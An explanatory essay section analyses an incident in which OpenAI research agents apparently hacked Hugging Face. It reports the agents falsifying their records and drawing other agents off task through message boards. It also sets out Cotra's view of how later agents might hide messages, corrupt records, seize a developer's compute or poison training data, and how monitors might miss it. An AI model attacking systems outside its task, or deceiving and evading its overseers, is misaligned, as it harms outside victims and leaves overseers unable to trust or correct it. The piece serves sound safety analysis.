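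Most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyze them. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators found no specific case of deliberately misleading analysis, but they couldn't rule it out.

On their first two visits, the three specialists had about 285 transcripts, which contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They didn't discover that agents had falsified parts of their records until the third visit, when they had about 1,300 transcripts. In all, they used about $400,000 worth of AI processing. If specialists needed that much to understand an attack that was already over, staff facing a live alarm can't expect to understand it fully before they act.

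### Whether a later warning would be as clear

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra says the incident might be "the clearest warning shot we ever get" for loss of control, because the agents were unusually capable but had almost no interest in hiding from people. They could carry out a long and difficult plan, but they left readable messages and explained in their reasoning what they were doing.

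She expects later agents to pay more attention to people, either because training includes more human judgement or because the models generalise better. They might then hide their messages, damage the records that investigators rely on, or reason in a form that people can't read. They might also have no reason to attack another company. If they instead secretly took over computing power inside their own developer, or corrupted the training data of its next model, outsiders might never hear of it.

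Cotra also worries about how companies respond. OpenAI locked away the research model after its reasoning had revealed so much, and a developer that tries a slightly different training method next time may get a model that still has the problem but doesn't show it. This resembles her earlier argument about Alex, in which correction removes careless cheating but leaves patient cheating. She thinks training directly against a monitor would be much worse, and that companies should instead remove the tasks that encourage cheating. She would also like researchers to keep studying the locked model under secure conditions.

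OpenAI's report contains the strongest case for a less alarming reading. The company calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their work. The agents lacked safeguards that customers' copies have. In early experiments, OpenAI found that its usual product instructions and tools could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session OpenAI tested.

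Another reason for caution is that Hugging Face was unusually easy to break into. *The first known runaway AI agent* (Willison, 2026) cites the writer Martin Alderson's observation that the platform has many services that run strangers' code and models. The same agents might have failed against a company with fewer such services.

These are good reasons not to treat the attack as typical of AI in ordinary use, but they don't make it a freak event. The first note on the message board was about a missing file, and customers' agents often run into missing files. A hundredfold reduction may also be too small for a very large fleet. If, without safeguards, 2% of agents on a hard task would attack outside systems, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.02%, or 2,000 cases in ten million such tasks. The second model would have to catch those, and it might share the agents' blind spots.

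The safeguards also don't restrain agents that a developer deliberately tests without them. Developers need such tests to learn what their models can do, which is why Cotra argues against giving them up. Developers will therefore keep running capable models with fewer restrictions than the public versions, and protection has to come from the sandbox, the monitoring and the people who respond.

It is too early to know whether Cotra is right that no clearer warning will come. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, and Willison (2026) noted in August that a model from Meta had also hacked another company during testing. So warnings of this general kind were still appearing after the attack on Hugging Face. But when a model attacks another company, the victim may detect it and make it public, and an attack inside a developer's own systems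 has no outside victim to do this. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported the June break-in at OpenAI only in August, after the company's researchers had described it in public.
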